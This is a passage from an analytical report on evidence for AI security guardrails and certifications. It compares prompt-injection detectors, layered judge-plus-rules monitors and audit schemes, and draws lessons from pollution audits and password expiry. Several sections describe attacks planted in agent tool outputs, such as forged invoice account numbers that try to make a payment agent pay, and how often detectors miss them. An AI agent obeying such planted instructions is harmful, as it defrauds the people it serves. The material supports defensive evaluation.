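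However, F5 "engaged" the laboratory to assess F5's product, and the 97% claim comes without a false-alarm rate. SecureIQLab's method for AI firewalls includes 8 false-alarm scenarios alongside 24 adversarial ones, so a buyer can reasonably ask F5 for the false-alarm results. A public comparison of several products would be more useful. AMTSO, a standards body for security testing, lists such a test in *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), with a publication date of 20 July, but SecureIQLab does not seem to have published results for each product.

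On its *Prisma AIRS* product page, Palo Alto Networks describes its platform in more general terms, promising protection against prompt injection, model tampering and threats to agents. The company also advertises that it was named "Company to Beat" in AI security for a second year. The title may reflect a strong product range, but it doesn't measure errors.

In 2025, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, compared the built-in guardrails of three cloud platforms. Highly sensitive guardrails often mistook harmless requests for threats, particularly requests to review code, which is why a buyer should ask for a test. Palo Alto Networks competes with the products it tested, so it would be worth having someone else run the same test on those products and Palo Alto Networks' own.

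Huawei advertises that its HiSecEngine USG6855G firewall met the industry standard. A laboratory at China's electronics standardisation institute announced the result in September 2026, among its first for AI firewalls. The report on the Chinese news site 东方网, *中国电子技术标准化研究院赛西实验室首批人工智能防火墙测评* (2026), says the firewall accurately identifies unknown malicious traffic and AI-generated attacks. It gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate, so the reported pass is evidence only that the firewall conforms to the standard.

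Vague accuracy claims carry some legal risk in the United States, where the Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that couldn't support theirs.

### Prediction Guard's 100% scores

Prediction Guard, which sells a control layer for agents, has published one of the more detailed self-tests. Over two semesters, six students at Purdue University built ten deliberately vulnerable agents, one for each risk on OWASP's agentic list. They attacked each agent with the product off and then with it on. *Red-Teaming Agentic AI* (Shirodkar, Nain and colleagues) reports that the product blocked 100% of attacks in five of the ten categories.

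These percentages come from few test cases. In the two worst categories, memory poisoning and cascading failures, the product blocked 1 of 3 attacks. Other categories scored 75% and 80%, which would fit 3 of 4 and 4 of 5. If a category with a 100% score also had three cases, a product that stops only 37% of such attacks would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). With five cases, a product that stops 55% would have about the same chance.

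The test also mostly measured one filter across its ten categories, because the safeguards for eight of them included the same kind of injection detection, alone or with something else. The perfect score for rogue agents seems to have depended on a confirmation step that the students had prototyped themselves, although the article presents it as "out-of-the-box" protection.

Prediction Guard's overall figures are slightly inconsistent. It reports that attack success fell from 81% to 23% and describes this as "blocking 77% of the attacks that succeeded against the unprotected agents". That fall is a reduction of about 72%. Blocking 77% would have lowered the success rate to about 19%.

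The test also had no legitimate requests, so a product that blocked everything would have scored 100% in every category. Still, testing the same agents with and without the control is much better than filling in a coverage mapping. Prediction Guard also published its two scores of 33% and has since released changes to address them, but the article doesn't report a retest.

### Independent comparisons

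Outsiders have had trouble testing commercial products. *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025) identified 13 products, nine of them closed-source, but tested only seven because too few proprietary vendors took part. Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) left out commercial services because their terms restrict this kind of testing. Liu didn't test them either. The best independent evidence therefore covers models that anyone can download, and these may be better or worse than the products vendors sell.

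Liu's comparison is the most useful for agents. It tests fifteen detectors and two language-model judges on the kind of text that an agent's tools return. To produce harmless outputs, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model. Liu then planted attacks in the data, replayed the same calls and labelled any output that changed as injected. The comparison also uses a third benchmark, BIPIA, which consists of emails, tables and code with attacks inserted.

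To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts in each benchmark. The first column of figures below instead uses the default threshold and gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks with at least one false alarm.

| Detector | Harmless tasks stopped at default | Attacks caught: BIPIA | Attacks caught: AgentDojo | Attacks caught: τ-bench |
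|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 69.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 4.0% | 72.2% | 15.2% |
| Meta's Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 2.1% | 10.4% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 3.5% | 73.8% | 90.8% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

A buyer who chose by BIPIA scores would have picked PIGuard, which caught almost nothing on AgentDojo. The fifteen detectors' rankings on the two benchmarks were almost uncorrelated (0.01). False alarms were more predictable, since detectors that flagged many harmless outputs on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other.

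Training data explains much of this. PIGuard's published training set includes 1,116 BIPIA inputs. It also includes most of the attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks whose instructions were in its training set and 55.8% of the others, so having seen the wording didn't help when the surrounding text was new. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks. It had been trained on documents and tool outputs with planted instructions, and Liu found no overlap between those and the test attacks.

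Liu's figures probably overstate how well the detectors work somewhat, since Liu chose each threshold using the same harmless texts that measured its false alarms. Both agent benchmarks are simulations, and Liu chose where to plant the attacks in τ-bench. But the test shows that a downloadable detector can catch most fixed attacks in agent data without stopping much legitimate work, and that this detector couldn't have been identified from a popular benchmark.

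Young found a similar drop with ten models that screen for harmful requests. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 91.0% on prompts from public datasets and 33.8% on 145 new prompts. The mix of prompts can explain at most part of that drop. Well over a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, but even if the model got every harmless public prompt right, it must have caught at least 83% of the harmful ones. It caught at most 36% of the harmful new prompts. The drop doesn't prove that the model had trained on the public prompts, because Young wrote the new ones and they may simply be harder.

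Results for a single product can vary just as much. LLM Guard, an open-source tool, was one of the two best overall in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*. In *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, by the consultancy Wavestone, it classified every prompt as harmless, while two other tools classified every prompt as malicious. Such extreme results may be due to poor settings rather than poor models. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026), which also promotes its own models, tested LLM Guard on attacks mixed with harmless prompts that use similar language. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the tool caught none of the attacks.

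A useless guardrail can get a mediocre F1 score if the test contains a high proportion of attacks. A tool that flags every prompt scores 0.67 when half the prompts are malicious, but only about 0.002 when there are 100 attacks in 100,000 requests.

None of these comparisons used an adaptive test. Defences with near-perfect published scores have done much worse in such tests. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) found this with its own detector, and Vissers describes similar results for products from several large companies in *Why AI security must move beyond guardrails*.

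### How the market grew

Companies kept buying guardrails as this evidence came in, and larger vendors bought guardrail makers. Check Point acquired Lakera, F5 acquired CalypsoAI and Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a market review from November, covers 46 vendor families and product offers. Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* puts the number of guardrail offerings in the hundreds, though Mindgard sells guardrail testing and benefits if buyers find the choice confusing.

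When a firewall supplier acquires a guardrail maker, its existing customers may be able to get the guardrail from it too. This convenience probably reduces the chance that anyone runs a separate trial. Bundling has a similar effect. The big cloud platforms include their own guardrails, and Equinix's *Securing and governing distributed AI with F5 AI Guardrails* promotes F5's product for use in Equinix data centres. Equinix argues for this location because prompts and responses travel over a private connection instead of the public internet. This could matter a lot to a bank, but it doesn't affect how many attacks the filter catches.

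A company that switches on a bundled guardrail may also keep its default settings, which can matter as much as the choice of product. Liu tested a detector called Sheltron, which accepts a label describing where each text came from. The detector wrongly flagged 85.6% of harmless τ-bench outputs when they carried the generic label "other", and 4.4% when they were labelled as tool results. A developer who overlooked the label field in the documentation would have had an almost unusable agent.

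Buyers found plenty of guidance, but little of it came from testing products. Frontier based its review on public documents, separated documented controls from claims and previews, and said the review was not a certification. Liu cites a 2025 comparison by Mozilla.ai that did test products and, based on BIPIA's email and table tasks, judged PIGuard effective against indirect injection. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Forrester analysts saw newly launched start-ups with large booths. Forrester's *Harness Up For Our Black Hat 2026 Recap* warns that "funding says nothing about product quality".

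Some vendors have started to support better testing. IT Brief Australia's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026) reported in March that the testing company NSS Labs had published a framework for evaluating guardrails, backed by F5, AWS and Microsoft. F5's *Evaluating enterprise AI security*, which introduces the second paper in the series, tells buyers to "demand measurable evidence, not architecture diagrams". This is good advice, and buyers could apply it to products from all three backers.

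### Guardrails as one layer

Vendors often reply that no single filter has to stop every attack. Unit 42 describes guardrails as an extra checkpoint that can catch what a model's training missed, and Shirodkar and colleagues call content filtering "necessary but not sufficient". Liu also recommends combining detectors with defences that limit what untrusted text can do. This position is reasonable, because a filter that catches half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed prevents half the damage.

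How much a filter adds depends on how many attacks it catches that the other controls miss. Suppose the invoice company's account check stops 90 of 100 forgeries and its filter, tested alone, stops 80. If the two fail independently, about 2 forgeries will get past both (10% × 20%). If their failures are related, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 10. At 10, the filter adds nothing because it misses every forgery that the account check misses.

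*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested language-model judges on 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 were harmful enough to block. Two judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. Adding the second judge helped much less than it would have if their errors were independent, because both missed the same 29 actions (5.2%) rather than about 6 (1.1%). Using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

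Combining fixed rules with a judge worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4%. If the rules and the judge failed independently, the pair would miss 1.4%, and it missed 1.3%, or 7 actions. This is encouraging for a company that already enforces rules in code and wants to add a filter, though Yang says the intervals are too wide to establish independence. Even if the rules do fail independently of the judge, they can still fail often, as they did in a set of cloud and infrastructure cases they hadn't been written for, where they missed 46 of 87 harmful actions.

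Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole system either. Yang added a set of cloud rules that cut the rule layer's misses by 20%. But adding them to a system with any three of the judges stopped no more harmful actions, because the judges were already catching the ones the new rules caught.

The results also depend on what happens to doubtful cases. One judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the person stops all of them and 9.8% if the person stops none. A vendor that counts every referral as a success therefore assumes that the person stops every harmful action referred to them.

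Extra layers usually add false alarms, since any one layer can interrupt a task. Two filters that each flag 1% of harmless requests will together flag up to 2%. An attacker can also look for attacks that get past every layer, which Yang didn't test. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) points out that attacking safeguards separately isn't enough to measure this, because in a real system every safeguard receives the same prompt. It therefore takes the prompts produced by attacking one safeguard and tests them on all the others.

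The invoice company could test the layered-defence argument by running its trial of forged and genuine bills on the whole system, with and without the filter. It could also repeat the comparison with the account check switched off, because a filter that normally adds nothing might still be worth having if somebody misconfigures that check.

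## Certificates for AI management and for agents

A buyer who can't test a supplier's agent often asks for a certificate instead. Suppose the invoice company stops running its own agent and rents one from a supplier that has passed audits under ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI, and SOC 2 covers the security controls a company says it operates. AIUC-1 was written for agents and is the only one of the three that requires testing them with simulated attacks.

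### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organization manages AI, as ISO 9001 does for quality. A company decides which of its AI work the system covers, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks, chooses controls, audits itself and corrects what it finds. Independent certification bodies, not ISO, issue the certificates after reviewing the company's documents and then checking that staff follow them. They return each year for a smaller audit and repeat the full one after three years.

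One of the standard's controls, on verification and validation, requires the company to define and document how it tests an AI system and to specify criteria for using those tests. The supplier might write a plan to run 200 sample invoices before each release and to hold back any version that pays fewer than 98% of them correctly. The auditor asks for the plan, the criteria, the latest results and proof that somebody acted on failures, and the supplier conforms if the records match the plan.

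The supplier has measured the agent's behaviour, but against criteria it chose itself. A good auditor might object if the plan contained no forged invoices, especially if the supplier's risk assessment mentioned fraud. But the standard doesn't set a number of forgeries or a pass mark. Two suppliers could hold the same certificate even if one supplier's agent paid 1% of forged invoices and the other's paid 30%.

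### SOC 2

SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). A SOC 2 audit produces a report, although many people call it a certificate. The supplier's management describes its system and controls, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls meet the institute's criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated over a period, often three to twelve months.

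Every SOC 2 report covers security. The supplier can add other categories, including processing integrity, which concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately. A company renting a payment agent would probably care about processing integrity, so it should check whether the report covers it.

The security criteria require a company to test and approve changes to its software. To meet them, the supplier might state that a second engineer approves every change to the agent's instructions before release. If the supplier made 240 changes in the year, the auditor might pick 25 and check each one's ticket for an approval dated before the release. If 12 of the 240 had skipped approval, a random sample of 25 would miss all 12 about a quarter of the time.

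Accountants call this a test of "operating effectiveness", a term that could easily mislead a buyer. It means that the control operated as management described it, so the result is conformity evidence. SOC 2 does not require the auditor to run the agent. If two engineers properly approve a change that makes the agent more likely to obey a hidden instruction in an invoice, the auditor would record no exception.

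### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, wrote AIUC-1 and offers audits and liability insurance along with it, according to Fortune (2025). In the certification process described by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC first helps the supplier fix gaps in its policies and software. It then tests the agent for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage, false output and unsafe tool calls. An audit of the evidence follows.

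For unsafe tool calls, the audit evidence for the invoice agent might be a written list of permitted tools and the settings that enforce it. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains that BSI, the British standards company, carries out this audit, assessing governance, policies and operational controls. In the technical test, AIUC might plant a new account number in an invoice and see whether the agent calls the payment tool. This test measures the agent's behaviour, which is much closer to what the invoice company wants to know than a change ticket is.

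A pass omits most of the test result, so the buyer should ask how many attacks AIUC tried, how many succeeded, whether the testers adapted them, and which tools were connected during the test. The supplier has some say in what the certificate covers, so the buyer may get a version of the agent with tools that nobody tested.

AIUC also combines roles that other schemes keep apart. It writes the standard, helps the supplier meet it, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. International rules for management-system certification forbid a certification body from consulting on the systems it certifies. Fixing faults before a test is good for safety, but if AIUC tests the agent with the same attacks it used to find the faults, the score will be too high, as were the scores for the checklists that Johnson and Naimi tuned on their own test tasks.

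Insurance might keep testers honest, because an insurer that pays for failures has a reason to find them first. AIUC's Rune Kvist made a related argument to Fortune, that independent bodies, rather than Toyota, crash-test cars. But AIUC is less independent than this comparison suggests, because it also helps fix the agents it tests.

How much the insurance helps depends on AIUC's share of each loss. Suppose AIUC earns €30,000 from certifying and insuring an agent that might cause an insured loss of €1 million. If AIUC bears the whole loss, it loses money on average when the chance of that loss is above 3%. If other insurers bear 90% of the loss and AIUC still keeps its €30,000, it loses money on average only when the chance is above 30%.

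No one seems to have published a comparison of agent incidents at companies with and without any of these certificates. Even a large difference would be hard to interpret, since careful companies may be more likely to seek a certificate. AIUC's insurance claims could eventually provide better evidence. If AIUC insures only certified agents, it will have no uncertified group for comparison, but it could check whether agents that did better in its tests led to fewer claims.

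### Who pays, and why buyers ask

Under all three schemes, the supplier chooses its auditor and pays for the audit. The buyer, who relies on the result, usually does neither.

Buyers ask for certificates because they have too many suppliers to inspect. *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement* (Underhill, 2026) reported that large companies increasingly use SOC 2 audits to judge a supplier's security before buying. Certificates can also matter in law, since under some statutes a company that follows a recognised standard is presumed to comply.

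Sellers of compliance software advertise compliance as a way to win customers. Scytale sent billboards and an LED truck around New York's Tech Week to warn start-ups that a prospective customer had just asked for a SOC 2 report they didn't have (Constantin, 2026, *While tech week talks AI*). Christina Cacioppo, who runs its competitor Vanta, told Fortune (2024) that a company's first certification opens new markets. She also argued that companies will invest more in security if they can tie it to revenue. More investment is plausible when customers look at the security itself. If they only check that a report exists, the supplier has a reason to buy the quickest audit that produces one.

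Nobody knows exactly how many SOC 2 reports exist, because there is no public register and companies usually share them under confidentiality agreements. But they are clearly common among start-ups. Just one compliance-software company, Delve, founded in 2023, said in March 2026 that it had more than 1,700 customers.

According to Delve, such software connects to a customer's systems, collects information such as staff lists, and supplies templates for policies and board minutes. Auditors review the evidence on a dashboard. The software also provides a draft report for the customer to edit, and Delve says a licensed auditor tests the controls and issues the final version.

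Much of this is useful. Software can check every employee's account each day, whereas a person with a spreadsheet might check 25 accounts once a year. But the software also makes it much easier to produce a file that looks complete, and an auditor who sees only the file can't tell whether the board meeting took place.

### The allegations against Delve

On 18 March 2026, an anonymous writer who claimed to be a former client accused Delve of selling false compliance. The post, *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), alleged that the company produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them and skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant. It also alleged that Delve's "US-based auditors" were Indian certification mills operating through shell companies.

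In *The Delve Scandal*, a report for the business magazine *Inc.*, Sherry traces the accusations to a leak. In December, a few hundred clients heard that their audit reports had been exposed in a public spreadsheet. The leaker said the reports were all identical, and DeepDelver's post compared several that described the effectiveness of a security procedure in the same words.

Delve denied all this in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it doesn't issue reports, that customers may choose their own auditor or one from its network of accredited firms, and that its templates are only starting points. It also said that overlap between reports is normal because many companies adopt the same standard controls. In a later statement, Delve said the posts relied on fabricated claims and on screenshots and data taken out of context.

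Delve's explanation could account for identical descriptions of controls, but it would be less convincing if the test results were identical too. If 10% of honest audits find an exception, about 30 of 300 reports should contain one. Counting exceptions would therefore be a better check than comparing wording.

Delve doesn't sign the reports, but an audit firm that gets its work through a software company has a reason to please that company as well as the client. This would be a problem even if every allegation against Delve were false.

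Several customers distanced themselves. Lovable, which makes a popular coding tool, said it had already moved to Vanta in late 2025. 11x, which sells AI sales agents, said it would change provider. Bland, which builds agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to review its materials. The dictation company Wispr Flow ran an internal audit, found gaps "between policy and implementation" and hired another compliance company, Drata. Wispr Flow's response is the most informative because somebody compared the documents with what the company did. The gaps don't prove fabrication, since a careful audit would probably find similar ones at many young companies.

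The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. In a video on 3 April, Delve's founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign". A timeline republished by Infinity Compliance says that chief executive Karun Kaushik apologised the next day for operational gaps during rapid growth. He offered every customer a free repeat audit and announced a new network of auditors. In announcing the changes, Delve maintained that it had never faked evidence.

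A bad report can be worse for customers than none. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that the companies that relied on flawed certifications may be the ones facing liability. Even if every one of these reports had been honest, a buyer of Bland's phone agent would not have learned from a SOC 2 report how often a caller could talk the agent into revealing another customer's details.

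### Privacy seals on websites

Even a genuine certificate can mislead buyers. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studies two privacy seals that websites could buy and display, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what sites reported about themselves, while BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail.

Edelman compared the seals with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. The software entered a new email address in each web form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the programs it found on separate virtual computers to check for spyware. The comparison covered about half a million of the most popular sites.

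| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites carry it more often than untrustworthy ones. About 0.17% of the trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. Edelman attributes this difference to adverse selection, meaning that sites with something to hide had more to gain from a seal and could get one easily. The difference remained after Edelman accounted for a site's popularity and type, and among sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

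The evidence in favour of BBBOnLine is weaker. If its 287 sites were untrustworthy at the general rate, about seven of them would be, and the probability of finding three or fewer would be about 7%. Edelman writes that the good result also held among complex sites, but the coefficient printed for them is negative. The scheme also had trouble growing. It had issued only 631 certificates and had a backlog of applicants, and it later stopped accepting new applicants.

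TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Those changes may have helped, and Edelman's comparison can't show whether the sites would have been worse without them. SiteAdvisor also measured things the seal didn't cover, such as how much email a site sent, which TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't limit. Edelman argues that consumers took the seal as a general sign of good conduct anyway. Edelman's paper discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

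TRUSTe's enforcement record supports Edelman's criticism. TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything. Its membership may also have become less trustworthy. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so this trend is less certain than the main comparison.

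The result doesn't transfer directly to SOC 2, where an accountant examines evidence and the buyer may have security staff who read the report. The kinds of suppliers that get certified may also differ. If large customers demand SOC 2 from everyone, good and bad suppliers will both get it, and buyers will learn little from whether a supplier has a report. Researchers could easily test AIUC-1 for adverse selection by running the same attacks on certified and uncertified agents that do similar jobs and comparing the failure rates.

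### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Researchers ran a large randomised trial to test whether it matters who pays the auditor. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution three times a year. The rules already included safeguards. Auditors had to have technical qualifications, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports.

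Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that the system had largely failed anyway. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

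Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the old system. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution below the legal limit, often only just below it. The new system cut false passes by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

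About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it reserved its harshest penalties for the worst readings, so the dirtiest plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Duflo and colleagues made all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat visits or the higher pay. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Still, AI certification has the same conflict of interest, which qualification rules and threats of punishment hadn't fixed in Gujarat.

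Repeat checks would be the easiest part to copy. A second accountant could reopen the same 25 change tickets, and another laboratory could rerun AIUC's attacks, allowing for some variation in how the agent responds. If a repeat check cost €5,000 and one audit in five were checked, the average audit would cost €1,000 more. Random assignment would be harder because it needs a body that suppliers can't easily avoid, such as the state regulator in Gujarat.

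Gujarat's auditors measured pollution, the harm itself, so more honest readings gave the regulator something to act on. The same reform applied to SOC 2 would produce more honest accounts of who approved which change, but the buyer would still have to find out separately whether the agent pays forged invoices. AIUC-1 would probably gain more from the reform, because its tests already measure what agents do.

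### The case for certifying management

ISO/IEC 42001 certifies an organisation, so criticising it for not being a product test is a little unfair. A test result can go out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model or connects another tool. The buyer then depends on the supplier to notice the change, run the tests again and stop a bad release. An auditor can check whether the supplier has been doing this, which a single round of test attacks can't show.

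Certification also makes companies do basic work that many have put off, judging by the survey AWS commissioned. A company preparing for an ISO audit has to decide who is responsible for each system, write down the risks and keep records. If its agent later pays the wrong account, the company should at least know whom to contact and where to find the logs.

A shared audit also saves effort. If 50 customers would each spend two days examining the supplier's controls, one audit that satisfies them all replaces 100 days of work. Without it, smaller customers might not examine the controls at all. The Gujarat trial supports auditing as much as it counts against the usual way of paying for it, since plants polluted less when the audits became reliable.

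These benefits depend on buyers using the certificate for the right purpose. Some government buyers require laboratory tests as well. The invoice company can more simply ask its supplier for the test plan and results that the ISO auditor reviewed. If the plan contains no forged invoices, the company can send some to a test copy of the agent before connecting the agent to the bank.

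## Password expiry and phishing training

Controls for AI agents are too new to show how long a rule lasts after it does badly in tests, but older security rules give a better idea. Password expiry makes people choose a new password every few months, whether or not anyone has stolen the old one. The US Defense Department recommended it in 1985, but researchers didn't publish the first large test of it until 2010. Some organisations still require it.

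### The reasoning in 1985

The *Department of Defense Password Management Guideline* (Brand and Makey, 1985) gave two reasons for making passwords expire. Changing a password locks out an intruder who has stolen it without anyone noticing. A shorter lifetime also allows an intruder fewer guesses at each password.

They put the second reason into a formula. The chance of guessing a password during its lifetime is L × R / S, where L is the lifetime in days, R is the number of guesses per day and S is the number of possible passwords. In their example, an intruder on a slow modem could make 8.5 guesses a minute, or 12,240 a day. They wanted the chance of success to be at most one in a million, a value they called arbitrary. A six-month lifetime then required about 2.2 trillion possible passwords and a one-year lifetime twice as many, so in both cases the password needed nine random letters.

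Brand and Makey concluded that the lifetime wasn't critical in this example as long as people changed their passwords at least once a year. They recommended a one-year maximum, or a shorter one if there was a known threat. They also assumed that a computer would generate the passwords, because people choose ones that are easy to guess.

The formula gives the chance that an intruder guesses a single password, which makes frequent changes look more effective than they are. Changing passwords every quarter instead of every year cuts that chance to a quarter, but it also gives the intruder four passwords a year to attack. With nine random letters, the chance over a full year is about 0.8 in a million on either schedule. Adding a tenth letter would divide it by 26.

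### How expiry became standard

The National Bureau of Standards' *Password Usage* (1985) turned this kind of advice into a standard for federal agencies. The bureau, which later became NIST, reprinted the Defense Department's guidance in an appendix. It told agencies to put the password features they wanted into their procurement documents, so suppliers had a reason to build them. Each agency also had to write a compliance document explaining its choices. If an agency adopted only the basic criteria, the standard supplied the explanation for it to give, which was that it had analysed its security needs and the basic criteria met them.

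In *Auditing Password Usage*, Branstad and Gallegos then showed auditors how to check whether an organisation met the standard. Software made the standard easy to meet. Windows, for example, came to expire passwords on company networks after 42 days by default. An auditor could verify such a setting in a minute, but the check didn't show whether the setting had ever kept an intruder out.

An official at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) told the student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel (2003), that by January 2003 password expiry was common in business and spreading to universities. UNC was introducing it at the time. One first-year student said the existing system seemed pretty secure.

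The NIST appendix usually cited as the source of the 90-day password rule contains no such rule. It belongs to the *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, which NIST published in June 2004, after UNC had adopted expiry. In the guideline's worked examples, users change passwords every two years and every ten years. Press accounts often trace the expiry rule to Bill Burr, a NIST manager who wrote password guidance in 2003. According to *Why Your ‘Strong’ Password Isn’t That Strong* (Reilly, 2017), Burr recommended changing passwords every 90 days.

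Even two years was stricter than the guideline's own arithmetic required. In that example, the system locked an account for a day after six wrong guesses, which limited an intruder to 2,190 guesses a year. The guideline's limit was about 65,000 guesses over the password's life, so the password could have lasted almost 30 years.

The guideline also acknowledged that "we do not have much data on the passwords users choose". It predicted that people would satisfy rules about capitals and symbols in the most obvious way, and would write down passwords that were hard to remember. According to The Week's *The man responsible for most of your password headaches was wrong*, Burr later said he had looked for empirical data, found none and been under pressure to finish. In 2017 he told the Wall Street Journal that he regretted much of what he had done. His guidance probably did more to spread complicated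 passwords than to spread 90-day expiry, which was already well established.

### Guessing the new password from the old one

In *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010) tested the first reason given in 1985 for password expiry, that a change locks out someone who has stolen the old password. UNC, where all three worked, gave them data from 10,374 closed accounts used between 2004 and 2009. The university had required the owners to change their passwords every three months, and each account had 4 to 15 successive passwords.

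UNC supplied the passwords as hashes, scrambled versions that let a computer check a guess but not read the password. The researchers cracked about 31,000 of the 51,000 hashes. They listed 534 small edits people might make when a password expires, such as changing 1 to 2, changing ! to @ or moving the digits to the front. For each account, their software took an old password and tried to reach a later one with up to three edits, starting with the edits that had worked best on other accounts.

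It found the later password in 41% of accounts, in less than three seconds on average. This result applies to an offline attack, where the intruder has something like an encrypted file and can make unlimited guesses. A login page may lock the account after a few wrong guesses. In that setting, a single edit from a shortlist of 50 was enough to find the password for 17% of accounts, after about four guesses on average. An intruder limited to five guesses would have broken into about 13% of accounts.

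People also tended to repeat the same kinds of edits. Among users who had made an edit of this kind before, the offline attack succeeded 63% of the time. Strong passwords didn't reliably help. The attack worked on 40% of the accounts with the strongest passwords, compared with 22% of those in the second-weakest fifth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people who have worked hard on one good password may be unwilling to invent another.

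The 41% may be somewhat too high for the university as a whole, because the analysis covered only the 7,752 accounts for which the researchers had cracked a usable password. If none of the other accounts were vulnerable, the figure would fall to about 31%. The figure could also be too low, because a real intruder could try edits that weren't on the list.

Even taken at face value, the results show that expiry is weak but not useless. It stopped the offline attack on 59% of accounts, and it stopped 87% of attacks limited to five guesses. Zhang and colleagues still suggested that it might be right to abolish expiry and ask people for much stronger passwords instead.

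The study didn't measure break-ins. Shostack + Friends Blog's *The Security of Password Expiration* (2012) pointed out that no data compared how often intruders got into accounts under different expiry policies. It is also unclear how much expiry weakens passwords. Zhang and colleagues had no comparable accounts without expiry. *User Behaviors and Attitudes Under Password Expiration Policies*, by Habib, Emami Naeini and colleagues, investigated whether people respond to expiry by choosing weaker passwords or reusing old ones, but it relied on self-reports.

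### The most that expiry can do against guessing

In *Quantifying the security advantage of password expiration policies*, Chiasson and van Oorschot (2015) examined the other reason given in 1985 for password expiry, the risk of guessing. They calculated that the benefit was minor at best, and questionable given the drawbacks.

Suppose an intruder can try every possible password in exactly one year. Without expiry, the intruder is certain to succeed. If the user picks a new random password each quarter, the intruder can try a quarter of the possibilities before each change and succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Changing the password after every guess would only lower this to about 63%.

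Expiry does even less in most other cases. An intruder who would need 100 years to try every possible password has about a 1% chance of finding the right one in any given year, with or without quarterly changes. An intruder who needs only a day will find each new password long before it expires. These figures also assume that every new password is random, an assumption that the UNC accounts show is far too generous.

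### How long the reversal took

UNC discussed the rule fairly soon after the study. *Password changes to be less frequent* (The Daily Tar Heel, January 2013) reported that a faculty committee was considering yearly password changes. The committee first had to consult the group that managed accounts, which could take six to ten months.

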